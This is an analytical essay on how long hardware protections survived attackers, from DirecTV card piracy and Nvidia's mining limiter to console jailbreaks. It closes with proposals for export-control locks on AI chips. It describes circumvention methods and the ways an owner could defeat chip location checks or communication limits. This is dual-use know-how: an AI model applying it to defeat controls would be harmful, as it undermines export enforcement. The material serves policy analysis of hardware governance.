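DirecTV could reprogram the cards and the receivers over the air. In the 1990s it broadcast a program that searched each card for pirate code and damaged the software of any card that contained it. Pirates responded by modifying their cards and then making them read-only, so DirecTV could no longer change them.

DirecTV then used the receivers to enforce its card updates. According to The Register's sources among the pirates, it sent a few bytes to every H card and at the same time set the receivers to reject any card without those bytes. Owners of read-only cards lost their picture until they added the bytes by hand or made the card writable again. DirecTV repeated this until November 2000, sending 63 updates in total.

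By then the pirates had realized that the bytes formed a program, and they correctly predicted that it would let DirecTV disable their cards permanently. But a card without the bytes could not show television. On Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command that activated the program, which wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once.

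DirecTV never explained its method, and the pirates' descriptions differ. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* relays a pirate website's claim that the command corrupted the rewritable memory that controlled how the card started. The Register's version fits better with what happened when pirates tried to repair the cards. Earlier countermeasures had also trapped cards in loops, and pirates had freed them with "unloopers", which glitched the card by lowering its supply voltage, a method hobbyists used on consoles years later. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reports that ordinary unlooping failed on most cards hit in January, as one would expect if the loop was in memory that nobody could rewrite.

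Estimates of how many cards were disabled range from thousands, in The Register, to hundreds of thousands, in the Los Angeles Business Journal. An anonymous post in Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers* put the number at 100,000 and said the pirates had lost 98% of their ability to watch. The pirate website cited by Next TV estimated that 75 to 80% of hacked cards had failed. DirecTV called the operation its most successful so far but could not have counted the cards itself, because a satellite link carries data in only one direction. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that DirecTV could not identify the viewers who had hacked cards.

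Christopher Tarnovsky, the engineer who later read the Infineon security chip, said he created the countermeasure, according to a Wired article quoted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*. He had been a pirate before he joined NDS, the company that made DirecTV's cards.

### Out of the signal's reach

The same DirecTV spokesman described such countermeasures as "a short-term solution", and pirates were soon selling a way around this one. They put a circuit board in the receiver's card slot and connected it to a PC, which imitated a genuine card. The damaged H card sat in a separate reader attached to the PC. It could still help with decryption but no longer had any contact with the satellite signal, and the PC executed only the commands its owner wanted.

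This setup required a dedicated computer, a card programmer, the circuit board and several pieces of software, so it was much less convenient than a hacked card. But no command from DirecTV could destroy it. The operator of one pirate website predicted that it would work until DirecTV stopped sending the data stream for H cards.

DirecTV could not stop that stream while paying customers still had H cards. In April 2002 it began mailing its fourth generation of cards to more than ten million customers. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) reproduces the announcement, in which the company called its approach "renewable security". Customers had three weeks to activate a new card after it arrived, and those with several receivers had to put the right card in each.

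An executive quoted in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* put the cost of swapping more than 15 million cards at "several tens of millions of dollars." Next TV reported that each card cost less than $10. The price must have been far less, since at $10 each the cards would have cost $150 million before postage and customer support.

DirecTV planned to finish sending out more advanced cards in six months, but DirecTV Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2003 reported that the company was still sending them out and expected to finish by mid-2004. In April 2004, *Rogers woos signal thieves* (Kapica, 2004) reported that DirecTV was shutting down the data stream that hacked cards relied on, and that a Canadian cable company was trying to win over the people who had lost their free television. By 2008, satellite piracy had fallen far below its peak, according to *From the Eye of a Legal Storm,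 Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (Zetter, 2008).

A broadcaster that plans for stolen keys can avoid replacing every card. *Attacks on Pay-TV* includes a scheme with six rows of five keys, in which each card holds one key from every row. This allows

5⁶ = 15,625

different combinations. Suppose that pirates open two cards that have no keys in common. They learn two of the five keys in each row, which leaves 18 of the 30 keys secret. The broadcaster can then encrypt its next session key separately with each of those 18 keys. A genuine card can read one of these messages unless all six of its own keys are among the stolen ones. The share of cards in that position is

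(2/5)⁶ ≈ 0.41%.

With ten million customers, the broadcaster would have to replace about 41,000 cards, or 0.4% of the total. If pirates opened three suitable cards, that share would rise to 4.7%, and with four it would reach 26%. Five would expose every key, so a real system would need many more keys in each row. HDCP had a similar limit of 40 devices, but its licensing authority had no connection for sending new keys to screens already sold.

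DirecTV could control access through its link because viewers wanted the programming it carried, and those who refused an update lost their picture immediately. An AI chip can do useful work without contact with its maker, so a licensing scheme has to make the chip depend on that contact. For example, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes disabling a chip when it has no unused license.

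### A limit on one kind of computation

Nvidia's mining limiter had no such connection. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners earned money by guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle, and their income was proportional to the number of guesses they made per second, or hash rate. Nvidia therefore designed the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25, 2021, to mine Ethereum at about half its natural speed while running games normally. Nvidia later extended the limit to new units of other models and labeled them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR.

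Nvidia first told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, according to Windows Central's *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining*. On February 19, a spokesperson said there was "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS, Tom's Hardware reported. The driver is the program a computer uses to control its graphics card, and the BIOS is firmware stored on the card. Nvidia also said owners could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

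Nvidia did not publish the details of the handshake. In a design that fits the company's description, the chip would accept only firmware that Nvidia had signed, and the chip and firmware would work only with a driver that Nvidia had approved. An owner could edit the limiter out of the driver, but the card would reject the edited version. Nvidia soon showed by accident that at least part of the limiter was in the driver.

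### An approved driver without the limit

In mid-March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver for developers, version 470.05, to support a Linux feature in Windows. The driver lacked the complete code for slowing Ethereum mining. Two German technology sites confirmed that the card mined at full speed with it, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The first reports from Japan had also mentioned a special BIOS, as Tyson (2021) noted in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, but the driver alone was enough.

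Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found numerous copies already elsewhere on the internet. The driver lifted the limit only on a card in a fast slot with a monitor attached, or a cheap plug that imitated one. This did not suit mining farms that ran many cards from slow slots in a single computer, as they often do. Partly for this reason, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* warned of "major hurdles".

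The driver was genuine, so nobody had to break the handshake, and the card could not detect that Nvidia had approved the driver by mistake. The same thing can happen with any signed test program, debugging tool or factory loader. Hackers had already used a genuine factory loader against the Xbox 360.

Rollback protection, which blocks old software, did not help either, because driver 470.05 was newer than the drivers Nvidia had released for the card's launch. To block it, Nvidia would have had to raise the minimum version on every card already sold, and miners using 470.05 had no reason to install an update that did so. Petrie lists rollback protection among the features an AI chip would need for offline licensing. A mistaken release would keep working on such a chip until its owner installed a later version, unless the license required one. DirecTV had solved this problem by making its receivers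 reject cards without the latest bytes.

The risk grows with the number of files a vendor signs. If each release has a chance *p* of disabling the lock by accident, the chance of at least one such accident in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If, for illustration, each release had a 0.5% chance of containing the mistake, a vendor that signs 100 drivers would have a 39% chance of making it at least once. A vendor can reduce the risk by signing internal software with a separate key that retail chips do not accept.

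Some limits in Nvidia's drivers had even less protection. Direct data exchange between cards is useful for training AI models, and on the RTX 4090 only the driver blocked it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the startup Tiny Corp reverse-engineered the driver and published a modified version that enabled it, without needing a mistaken release from Nvidia.

### Recognizing the forbidden work

Even a perfect handshake would have protected only the limiter's code. The limiter also had to detect mining from a program's behavior, because Nvidia let owners run any program, whereas a console's signature check only verifies that the vendor approved a program. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, the limiter looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining.

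Nvidia did not name those attributes, but Ethereum mining has a distinctive pattern. For each guess, a card reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes, for a total of 8,192 bytes. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver about 360 billion bytes a second, which limits the card to

360,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 44 million

guesses a second. An unrestricted card came close to this, so mining kept the memory almost fully occupied with random reads. A limiter can look for that pattern, but it must not react to a game or a scientific program that happens to use memory in a similar way. The more cautious its maker is about slowing honest customers, the more room a miner has to stay just below the point at which it reacts.

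Miners could also switch to a currency the limiter did not target. Tyson reports that in some of the first supposed hacks of the RTX 3060, the miners were simply producing Ravencoin, to which the limit did not apply.

In August 2021 the developers of the mining program NBMiner found a way to run LHR cards at up to about 70% of full speed without a forged signature or a leaked driver. A card running at 70% earns 40% more than one held to 50%. Users set a target percentage and lowered it if the limiter still reacted. They could find the limiter's threshold by trial and error because they could see at once when their own cards had crossed it.

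On May 7, 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full mining speed on most LHR cards. NiceHash did not explain its method, so it is unclear whether the software disguised the mining or switched the limiter off. The criminal group Lapsus$ had stolen internal files from Nvidia that February and demanded that it remove the limiter, but nobody has publicly shown that NiceHash's method came from those files.

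| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | about 50% |
| mid-March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | 100% on the RTX 3060 in some configurations |
| August 2021 | NBMiner supports LHR cards | up to about 70% |
| May 7, 2022 | NiceHash releases its software | 100% on most LHR cards |
| September 15, 2022 | Ethereum ends mining | none |

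Ethereum mining was easy to detect in one respect, because all miners had to calculate exactly the same function for the network to accept their results. AI developers, by contrast, can change the size of a model, the order of calculations or the precision of the numbers, and the training still succeeds if the model is good enough. A limiter that detected today's training programs might not detect next year's.

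Unlike mining cards, which can work alone, the thousands of AI chips that train one large model have to exchange enormous amounts of data. This traffic distinguishes large-scale training from mining, so some proposals restrict communication between chips rather than their calculations. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that an owner could avoid restrictions on the direct links between chips by routing the data through the computers' ordinary processors. Developers are also working on ways to train a model across several distant clusters. If these methods perform well enough, monitoring only a chip's own connections may not reveal the size of the whole training run.

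## How long the protections lasted, and why

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than three weeks, six months or fourteen months, depending on how much of it had to fail to count as broken. Survival time here means the time from a product's release to a stated kind of public break, so a single console can also have several very different survival times.

### Eight consoles and three kinds of break

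Numbers in parentheses are months since release. The last column covers attacks on the root of trust, or on the code that runs just after it, if no update could block them on consoles already sold.

| Console | Release | First copied games | First unsigned code | First break at the root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 (at most 14) | about March 2002 (4) | February 2002 (3) |
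| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | spring 2006 (about 6) | February 2007 (15) | August 2011 (69) |
| Wii | November 2006 | early 2007 (about 3) | February 2008 (15) | by December 2010 (at most 49) |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 (45) | January 2010 (38) | January 2011 (50) |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | none public (over 156) | 2024 (about 128) | March 2026 (148) |
| Switch | March 2017 | mid-2018 (about 15) | February 2018 (11) | April 2018 (14) |
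| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | by September 2026 (at most 70) | October 2022 (23) | none public (over 72) |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October to early December 2026 (17 to 18) | October 2026 (17) | none public (18 so far) |

Some of these dates are only upper limits on when a protection failed. Hobbyists were already exploiting a flaw in the Wii's bootloader before December 2010, when bushing and colleagues counted 30 million vulnerable consoles out of 73 million sold. The Relapse jailbreak ran copied PlayStation 5 games in September 2026, but an earlier tool may have done so too.

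The Xbox 360's last entry is also debatable, because GliGli's reset glitch attacked the first loader and left the boot ROM's check intact. The entry belongs in the column because owners could always go back to a loader that the glitch worked on. The PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys don't count, because they let an attacker read the next program but not replace it.

The Switch 2 went on sale on June 5, 2025 (Dollosa, 2025, *Nintendo Switch 2 Vulnerability Uncovered One Day After Launch*). Hajhamid's jailbreak became public 504 days later. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, noted that it could not run copied games. Within weeks it could, as GamesRadar+ reported in *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here*. Nintendo had already blocked the jailbreak with an update on November 10, so the copies presumably run only on consoles whose owners have not installed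 it. Unsigned code ran sooner on four of the other seven consoles, so 504 days is not a record, despite Parreno's title.

### One console, several answers

The Xbox 360's protections lasted about six months, 15 months or almost six years, depending on which defeat is counted. Its disc drive was much less secure than its start-up chain, so pirates could play copied games long before anyone could start Linux. The Switch's three defeats came only a few months apart, because the flaw in Nvidia's boot ROM gave hackers full control of the console at once.

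Even "first unsigned code" can mean several things. On the day after the Switch 2's launch, David Buchanan showed a checkerboard pattern on its screen, which Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* described as custom code. Buchanan had used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker overwrites return addresses so that the processor runs short pieces of code already in memory. Nintendo had therefore approved every instruction that ran, but not the order in which they ran. A year later a hacker called Gezine announced a way into the console's userland that worked offline on all system versions, according to De Meo (2026), in *Nintendo Doubles Down on Switch 2 Security*. Depending on which event counts, the Switch 2 lasted one day, 13 months or 17 months. The table uses 17 months because Hajhamid's was the first public tool that let owners run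 their own programs with useful privileges.

It also matters how much work the owner has to do. Early modchips for the original Xbox required a lot of soldering. Steil describes a later method that needed only a USB stick and a copy of a game such as *MechAssault*. Xbox games did not carefully check the data in saved games, and Microsoft ran all games with full kernel privileges, so an overlong name in a saved game gave an attacker full control of the machine. Steil's group released this method in July 2003, about 20 months after the launch. That date is probably more relevant for most owners, who would never have soldered anything.

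### Why an average would mislead

Unsigned code first ran on the consoles in the table after an average of 31 months, or 18 months if the Xbox One is excluded. The median for all the consoles is 16 months. Using the earliest reported breaks for the Wii (one month) and the Switch 2 (one day), and the 12 months that bushing and colleagues give for the Xbox 360, lowers the median to 11 or 12 months.

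The last column has an additional problem, since nobody has publicly broken the PlayStation 5 or the Switch 2 at that level. Leaving them out would bias the result, because a console that lasts is more likely to be missing. Counting them as if they broke today would also be wrong. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the chances of getting past each break in turn:

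*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of consoles still unbroken and under observation just before a break, and *dᵢ* is the number that break at that point. The product includes every break up to time *t*. The original Xbox broke first, out of eight, and the Switch second, out of the remaining seven. The Switch 2 then drops out at 18 months, because no one knows what will happen to it after that. The Wii was the next of five to break and the PlayStation 3 the next of four. The estimated chance that a console's root of trust lasts five years is therefore

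7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.45.

With so few consoles, the usual 95% confidence interval around that 45% runs from about 8% to 82%. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the consoles are independent examples of the same thing. But Microsoft designed each Xbox after studying how hackers had broken the previous one, and many of the same people attacked several consoles.

A console also comes in several hardware revisions, and some resist attacks that work on others. ConsoleMods Wiki's *RGH* lists the Xbox 360's Winchester board as the only one on which the reset glitch does not work. Bliss works on the 2013 Xbox One but not on the One S or One X, and Sony corrected the permanent loaders in later PlayStation 3 models. If every revision had its own row, the table would have many more unfinished observations and its averages would rise. But the survival of newer revisions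 would not prove much. One broken console is often enough to extract a game or study the system software, so a hacker who can buy an older, breakable unit has little reason to attack a newer one.

### Dates that come too late

Public dates show when outsiders learned of a break, which can be long after someone achieved it. Steil's group had a working saved-game exploit for the Xbox in January 2003, six months before releasing it. At least five people or groups knew of the Switch's boot ROM flaw before the April 2018 leak. In November 2021, fail0verflow said they had extracted the PlayStation 5's root keys with software alone. The first public exploit for the console's kernel came 11 months later.

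The Xbox 360's hypervisor flaw became public in February 2007. Its finders had first worked with Microsoft to fix it, according to bunniestudios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, so a console with the latest update was already safe by the time most owners heard of the flaw. Bushing and colleagues' figure of 12 months is probably closer to the time of discovery, while publication came 15 months after launch. Neither figure measures how long it took before Linux could run on an updated console.

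TechSpot (2026) called Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One the "first public, reproducible breach" of the console's hardware defenses. An earlier breach that was kept private would not appear in any table, so survival times based on public dates are upper limits on how long a protection held.

Survival time also combines two quantities that have little to do with each other:

survival time = time before a capable person starts + time that person needs

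Gaasedelen began work on the Xbox One in early 2024, about 122 months into the 148 months its protection lasted, and took roughly 26 months to defeat it. Huang needed three weeks for the original Xbox, and Hajhamid needed about two weeks for the Switch 2. Others may have tried and failed during the Xbox One's first 122 months. But two consoles with equally good protection could last very different lengths of time if skilled people were interested in breaking only one of them.

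### The claim that locks fall to people who want Linux

Fail0verflow argued in 2010 that this interest was what mattered most. In the talk in which they announced the PlayStation 3's signing keys, they compared how long different devices had lasted and what the people who broke them had wanted:

| Device | Year given | Time until hacked | Hacked for | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | ? | piracy | – |
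| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux | pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Linux | – |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed it | homebrew, piracy | piracy |
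| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux | piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | homebrew, removing the SIM lock | piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | homebrew | piracy |

Hackers broke eleven of the thirteen devices within a year. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, and fail0verflow's explanation was that Sony had let owners install Linux, so skilled people had no reason to attack the console until Sony removed that option. On this account, the people with the skill to break a device usually want to use it as a computer, and pirates then benefit from their work.

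Steil had made a similar argument in 2005, concluding that "when you are fair, people don't fight you." Microsoft used a single protection to keep out Linux, homebrew and copied games, so three groups with little in common had a reason to attack the same system. The PlayStation 2 officially ran Linux, and according to Steil, no Linux hackers ever attacked it.

Steil's group had tried to put this into practice. After finishing the saved-game exploit, they spent months looking for a way to let the Xbox run Linux but not copied games, and they contacted Microsoft. They would have kept quiet about the holes if Microsoft had provided a way to run Linux. Microsoft did not respond, so they released the exploit, disguising how it worked and adding a lock to prevent other uses. Princeton CITP's *Freeing the Xbox* (2006) treated the episode as a public policy question.

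The group's next tool shows that such a separation was technically possible, at least for a while. It made the Xbox accept programs signed by either Microsoft or the group. Pirates could not use the tool directly because the group kept its key secret, but Steil expected them to work out the underlying method eventually.

### Sony's removal of Linux

The PlayStation 3 offers a better test than a comparison between different consoles, because Sony changed its policy on Linux while the hardware stayed much the same. The first models had a feature called Other OS, which let owners install Linux alongside the game system. Sony left the feature out of the slim model in September 2009, then removed it from the older models with an update on April 1, 2010, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online service and to games that required the new version. Sony eventually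 agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit by owners.

PSJailbreak went on sale in August 2010, less than five months after the April update and about a year after the slim model. This fits fail0verflow's "12 months" if counted from that model's release. Hackers needed 38 months to get past the PlayStation 3's restrictions, compared with 12 to 15 for the Xbox 360. Better engineering cannot explain the delay before 2010, since fail0verflow found the PlayStation 3 weaker than the Xbox 360 in important respects, such as its unencrypted main memory.

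The order of events fits the hypothesis less well. The abstract by bushing and colleagues says the first hacks came "soon after" Sony removed Other OS, but Hotz announced his attack in January 2010, more than two months before the April update that removed it. Sony removed the feature partly in response to that attack, though the removal also helped cause later ones. Other OS may have kept some people from wanting to attack the console, but it also gave those who did a convenient starting point, and Hotz began his attack from the Linux that Sony permitted.

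The Linux that Sony permitted could not use the console's 3D graphics, so even owners who were allowed to run it had a reason to get past the hypervisor. One exploit in fail0verflow's timeline gave Linux access to the graphics chip.

Another difficulty is that the PlayStation 3 reversed the order that fail0verflow's table suggests for most devices, because its homebrew developers built on an attack that someone else was selling. PSJailbreak was a commercial product that buyers used mainly to run copied games. Fail0verflow then used the same USB flaw to restore Linux and later found the signing keys.

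### Microsoft's developer mode

Microsoft lets anyone register a retail Xbox One and switch it into a developer mode that runs their own programs. A commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying in a talk that the company did this so that homebrew enthusiasts would have no reason to work with pirates. If the commenter is right, Microsoft did much what Steil had advised it to do in 2005. The commenter also said that programs in developer mode get less memory, that registration requires an identity document, and that consoles banned from Microsoft's online service cannot use the mode.

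The Xbox One lasted far longer than any other console in the table, as fail0verflow's hypothesis predicts. But Microsoft did not open developer mode until 2016, and for more than two years before that, the Xbox One was as closed as its rivals. Nobody publicly ran unsigned code on it during that period, which alone is longer than the Switch, the PlayStation 5 or the Switch 2 lasted.

Another Hacker News commenter suggested a simpler reason for the lack of interest: most of the console's games also ran on a PC, often in better quality. Pirates, cheaters and archivists could work there instead. This explanation is still about motive, but it applies to everybody, not just people who want Linux, and it would have held even if Microsoft had never offered developer mode.

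### How much the evidence supports

The hypothesis looks strong at first. The PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One are the only two of the eight consoles whose makers ever let owners run their own operating system or programs in this way, and they lasted longest before unsigned code ran outside those limits. If survival had nothing to do with permission, the chance that these two would take the top two places is

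1 / (8 × 7 / 2) = 1/28 ≈ 3.6%.

But fail0verflow formed their hypothesis after studying the PlayStation 3 and other consoles, so none of those can be used to test it. Only four consoles in the table came out after their talk. The Xbox One lasted longest of the four, but this would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

Fail0verflow also decided for themselves what each device had been "hacked for". They were homebrew developers who disliked piracy, and in 2018 they wrote that past experience had made them wary of releasing exploits that people might use mainly to copy games. Their classification may be honest and still give too little weight to other motives. People who wanted free games found their own way into both the Xbox 360 and the Wii. Pirates hacked the Xbox 360's disc drive about nine months before anyone published the hypervisor flaw, and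 modchips let Wii owners play copied games about a year before the saved-game exploit that ran homebrew.

The table seems to best describe devices on which an attacker has to run unsigned code before copying anything. Breaking such a device takes skills that homebrew developers have and enjoy using. Where attackers can target a disc drive or a smart card separately, money is enough of a motive, as it was for DirecTV's pirates.

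The competing explanation is that the Xbox One was better protected. The PlayStation 5 helps to separate the effect of protection from that of motive. Sony has never allowed Linux on it, and Nguyen and others worked hard to run Linux anyway. They succeeded on some software versions, but after six years nobody has publicly taken control of the console's boot ROM, so strong interest has not been enough at that level. Interest in the Switch was also strong, but its boot ROM contained a simple error, so attackers defeated the console's whole start-up chain in 14 months.

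These cases suggest that skilled people start attacking a device largely when they have a motive to, and that its engineering then determines how long they need. Letting owners run Linux or homebrew probably delays attacks, though nobody can say by how much, and it doesn't fix errors already in the silicon.

### Bans from online services

A vendor that loses control of a console can still control the services it connects to. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s, up to a million by press estimates, from its online service. The disc-drive hack still worked on those machines, but their owners had to buy another console to play against other people online.

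Nintendo used the same sanction on the Switch 2 almost at once. In June 2025 owners reported bans after using a cartridge that imitates game cards and holds copies of original Switch games. These copies ran without breaking any of the console's software protections, more than a year before the first copied Switch 2 games ran. In May 2025 Nintendo had changed its user agreement to reserve the right to make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the owner tampered with it.

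A ban, like Sony's update requirement for new games, works only on owners who want something the vendor still supplies. The vendor must also detect the modification, and the ban can punish the buyer of a secondhand console for what the previous owner did.

Few owners ever try to get around these protections. Fail0verflow counted one million users of their Homebrew Channel, a menu for starting homebrew on the Wii, among 73 million consoles, or about 1.4%. The count leaves out people who only used modchips, so it does not measure piracy, but it shows that nearly all owners can go on using a console as usual after its protections are completely broken. The Wii was a great commercial success even though it was among the first consoles in the table to be broken.

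### Lawsuits and prosecutions

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and distributing tools for doing so. Someone who does either deliberately for profit can go to prison for up to five years for a first offense. The Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions every three years. Phone owners have had one for jailbreaking since 2010. The Librarian has refused a general exception for consoles, but granted a narrow one in 2021 for repairing a console's disc drive.

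The law affected what researchers published, sometimes more than what they discovered. After Huang put the contents of the Xbox's flash chip on his website, a Microsoft lawyer called him. Steil's group avoided using Microsoft's key in their software, and Ferguson did not publish his attack on HDCP. If survival times are based on public dates, fear of a lawsuit can therefore make a protection seem to have lasted longer than it did.

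Sony's lawsuit against Hotz failed to contain the metldr keys he had released. The company sued on January 11, 2011, about a week after he posted them. Later that month, a federal judge in California ordered him to stop distributing the keys and hand over his equipment. The parties settled in March. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on circumventing the protection of Sony's products. By then many other people had copied the keys, and the suit had made them better known. The suit kept Hotz from working on the next PlayStation, but it could not restore the protection on existing consoles.

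Prosecutors had more success against a business, Team Xecuter, which sold modchips and software for the Switch and other consoles. Buyers relied on it for licenses and updates. In 2020 the United States charged three men with running the group. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty and in February 2022 received a 40-month prison sentence. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and another $10 million in a civil suit. Prosecutors said the group had cost game companies more than $65 million.

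The prosecution largely ended Team Xecuter's business, but cheap clones and an open design soon replaced its modchips. A court can reach a company's employees, bank accounts and customers, but once a design is public, shutting down any one maker may make no difference. The case probably protected Nintendo most while Team Xecuter's product was still difficult to copy.

### What the vendors spent

No console maker appears to have published what it spends on security. The known figures cover only small parts of the cost, such as DirecTV's card swap or Sony's reward to Jordy. Steil gives no price for the southbridge chips that Microsoft scrapped, and Chen's $600 was a target for the attacker's costs, not Microsoft's.

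Without such figures, nobody can calculate how much longer a protection lasts when a vendor spends more on it. Microsoft may have spent far more on the Xbox One than Nintendo and Nvidia spent on the Switch, or a similar amount more carefully. Some of the most damaging mistakes, such as Sony's repeated nonce and Nvidia's unchecked USB replies, would have cost almost nothing to avoid, while a custom processor for the original Xbox would have been expensive. So even if vendors disclosed their total budgets, those figures might predict survival poorly.

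## What hobbyist breaks imply for AI chips held by states

Governments have begun to consider console-like locks for AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers bring them in anyway. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes enforcing such rules in the chips themselves. It says much of the necessary technology is already in wide use, for example in the iPhone, which refuses unapproved apps. But it warns that commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state has the same physical access as a console owner and far more resources.

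### From location checks to off-switches

The simplest proposal is a location check. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key of its own and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* until the answer arrives limits the chip's distance *d* from the server:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. An owner can slow the answer down but not speed it up. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. However, the check locates the key rather than the chip. Someone who copied the key out of a chip could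 answer from anywhere, so the check is only as good as the chip's protection for its secrets.

Usage metering would count the operations a chip performs. Unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, a meter does not have to recognize a particular program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that the H100 already has such counters and that RAND, a research institute, has considered adding circuits to enforce a licensed maximum. Ansari thinks using the existing counters would be the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can reach them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

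CNAS would also give each chip a renewable operating license. A security module on the chip would check for a current license and up-to-date firmware, and would block the chip if it lacked either. Owners could then no longer keep old, flawed firmware for years, as PlayStation 5 owners do.

Petrie has designed an off-switch that is spread across the whole chip. As Ansari describes it, thousands of small blocks each check the license independently and control some circuit that the chip needs. With 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the total is below

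10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks contain only a public key, so reading one would not let anyone forge a license. An attacker who disables a single block also gains little. But if the blocks are copies of one circuit, a mistake in its design is in all of them.

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts the control in a single "guarantee processor" that monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. This processor resembles the Xbox One's security processor but sits in a sealed enclosure. It is easier to shield than thousands of blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only one processor. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down.

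These stronger designs are years away. Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip metering and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to have the feature. On that schedule, a project that began now would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

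Congress is considering something more modest. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month with Foster as a cosponsor, focuses on tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the current draft: facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. Of these, only location signals would depend on the chips withstanding tampering by their owners.

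The Senate version is stricter. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would have 180 days to add location checks to chips and would have to report any diversion or tampering. Stronger protections would follow in stages.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the legislative record in WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* lists a vote of 42 to 0. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office, reported that the act and two other chip export measures would go into the Senate's annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).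 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders might publish the defense package within days. The act was not yet law on December 5. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

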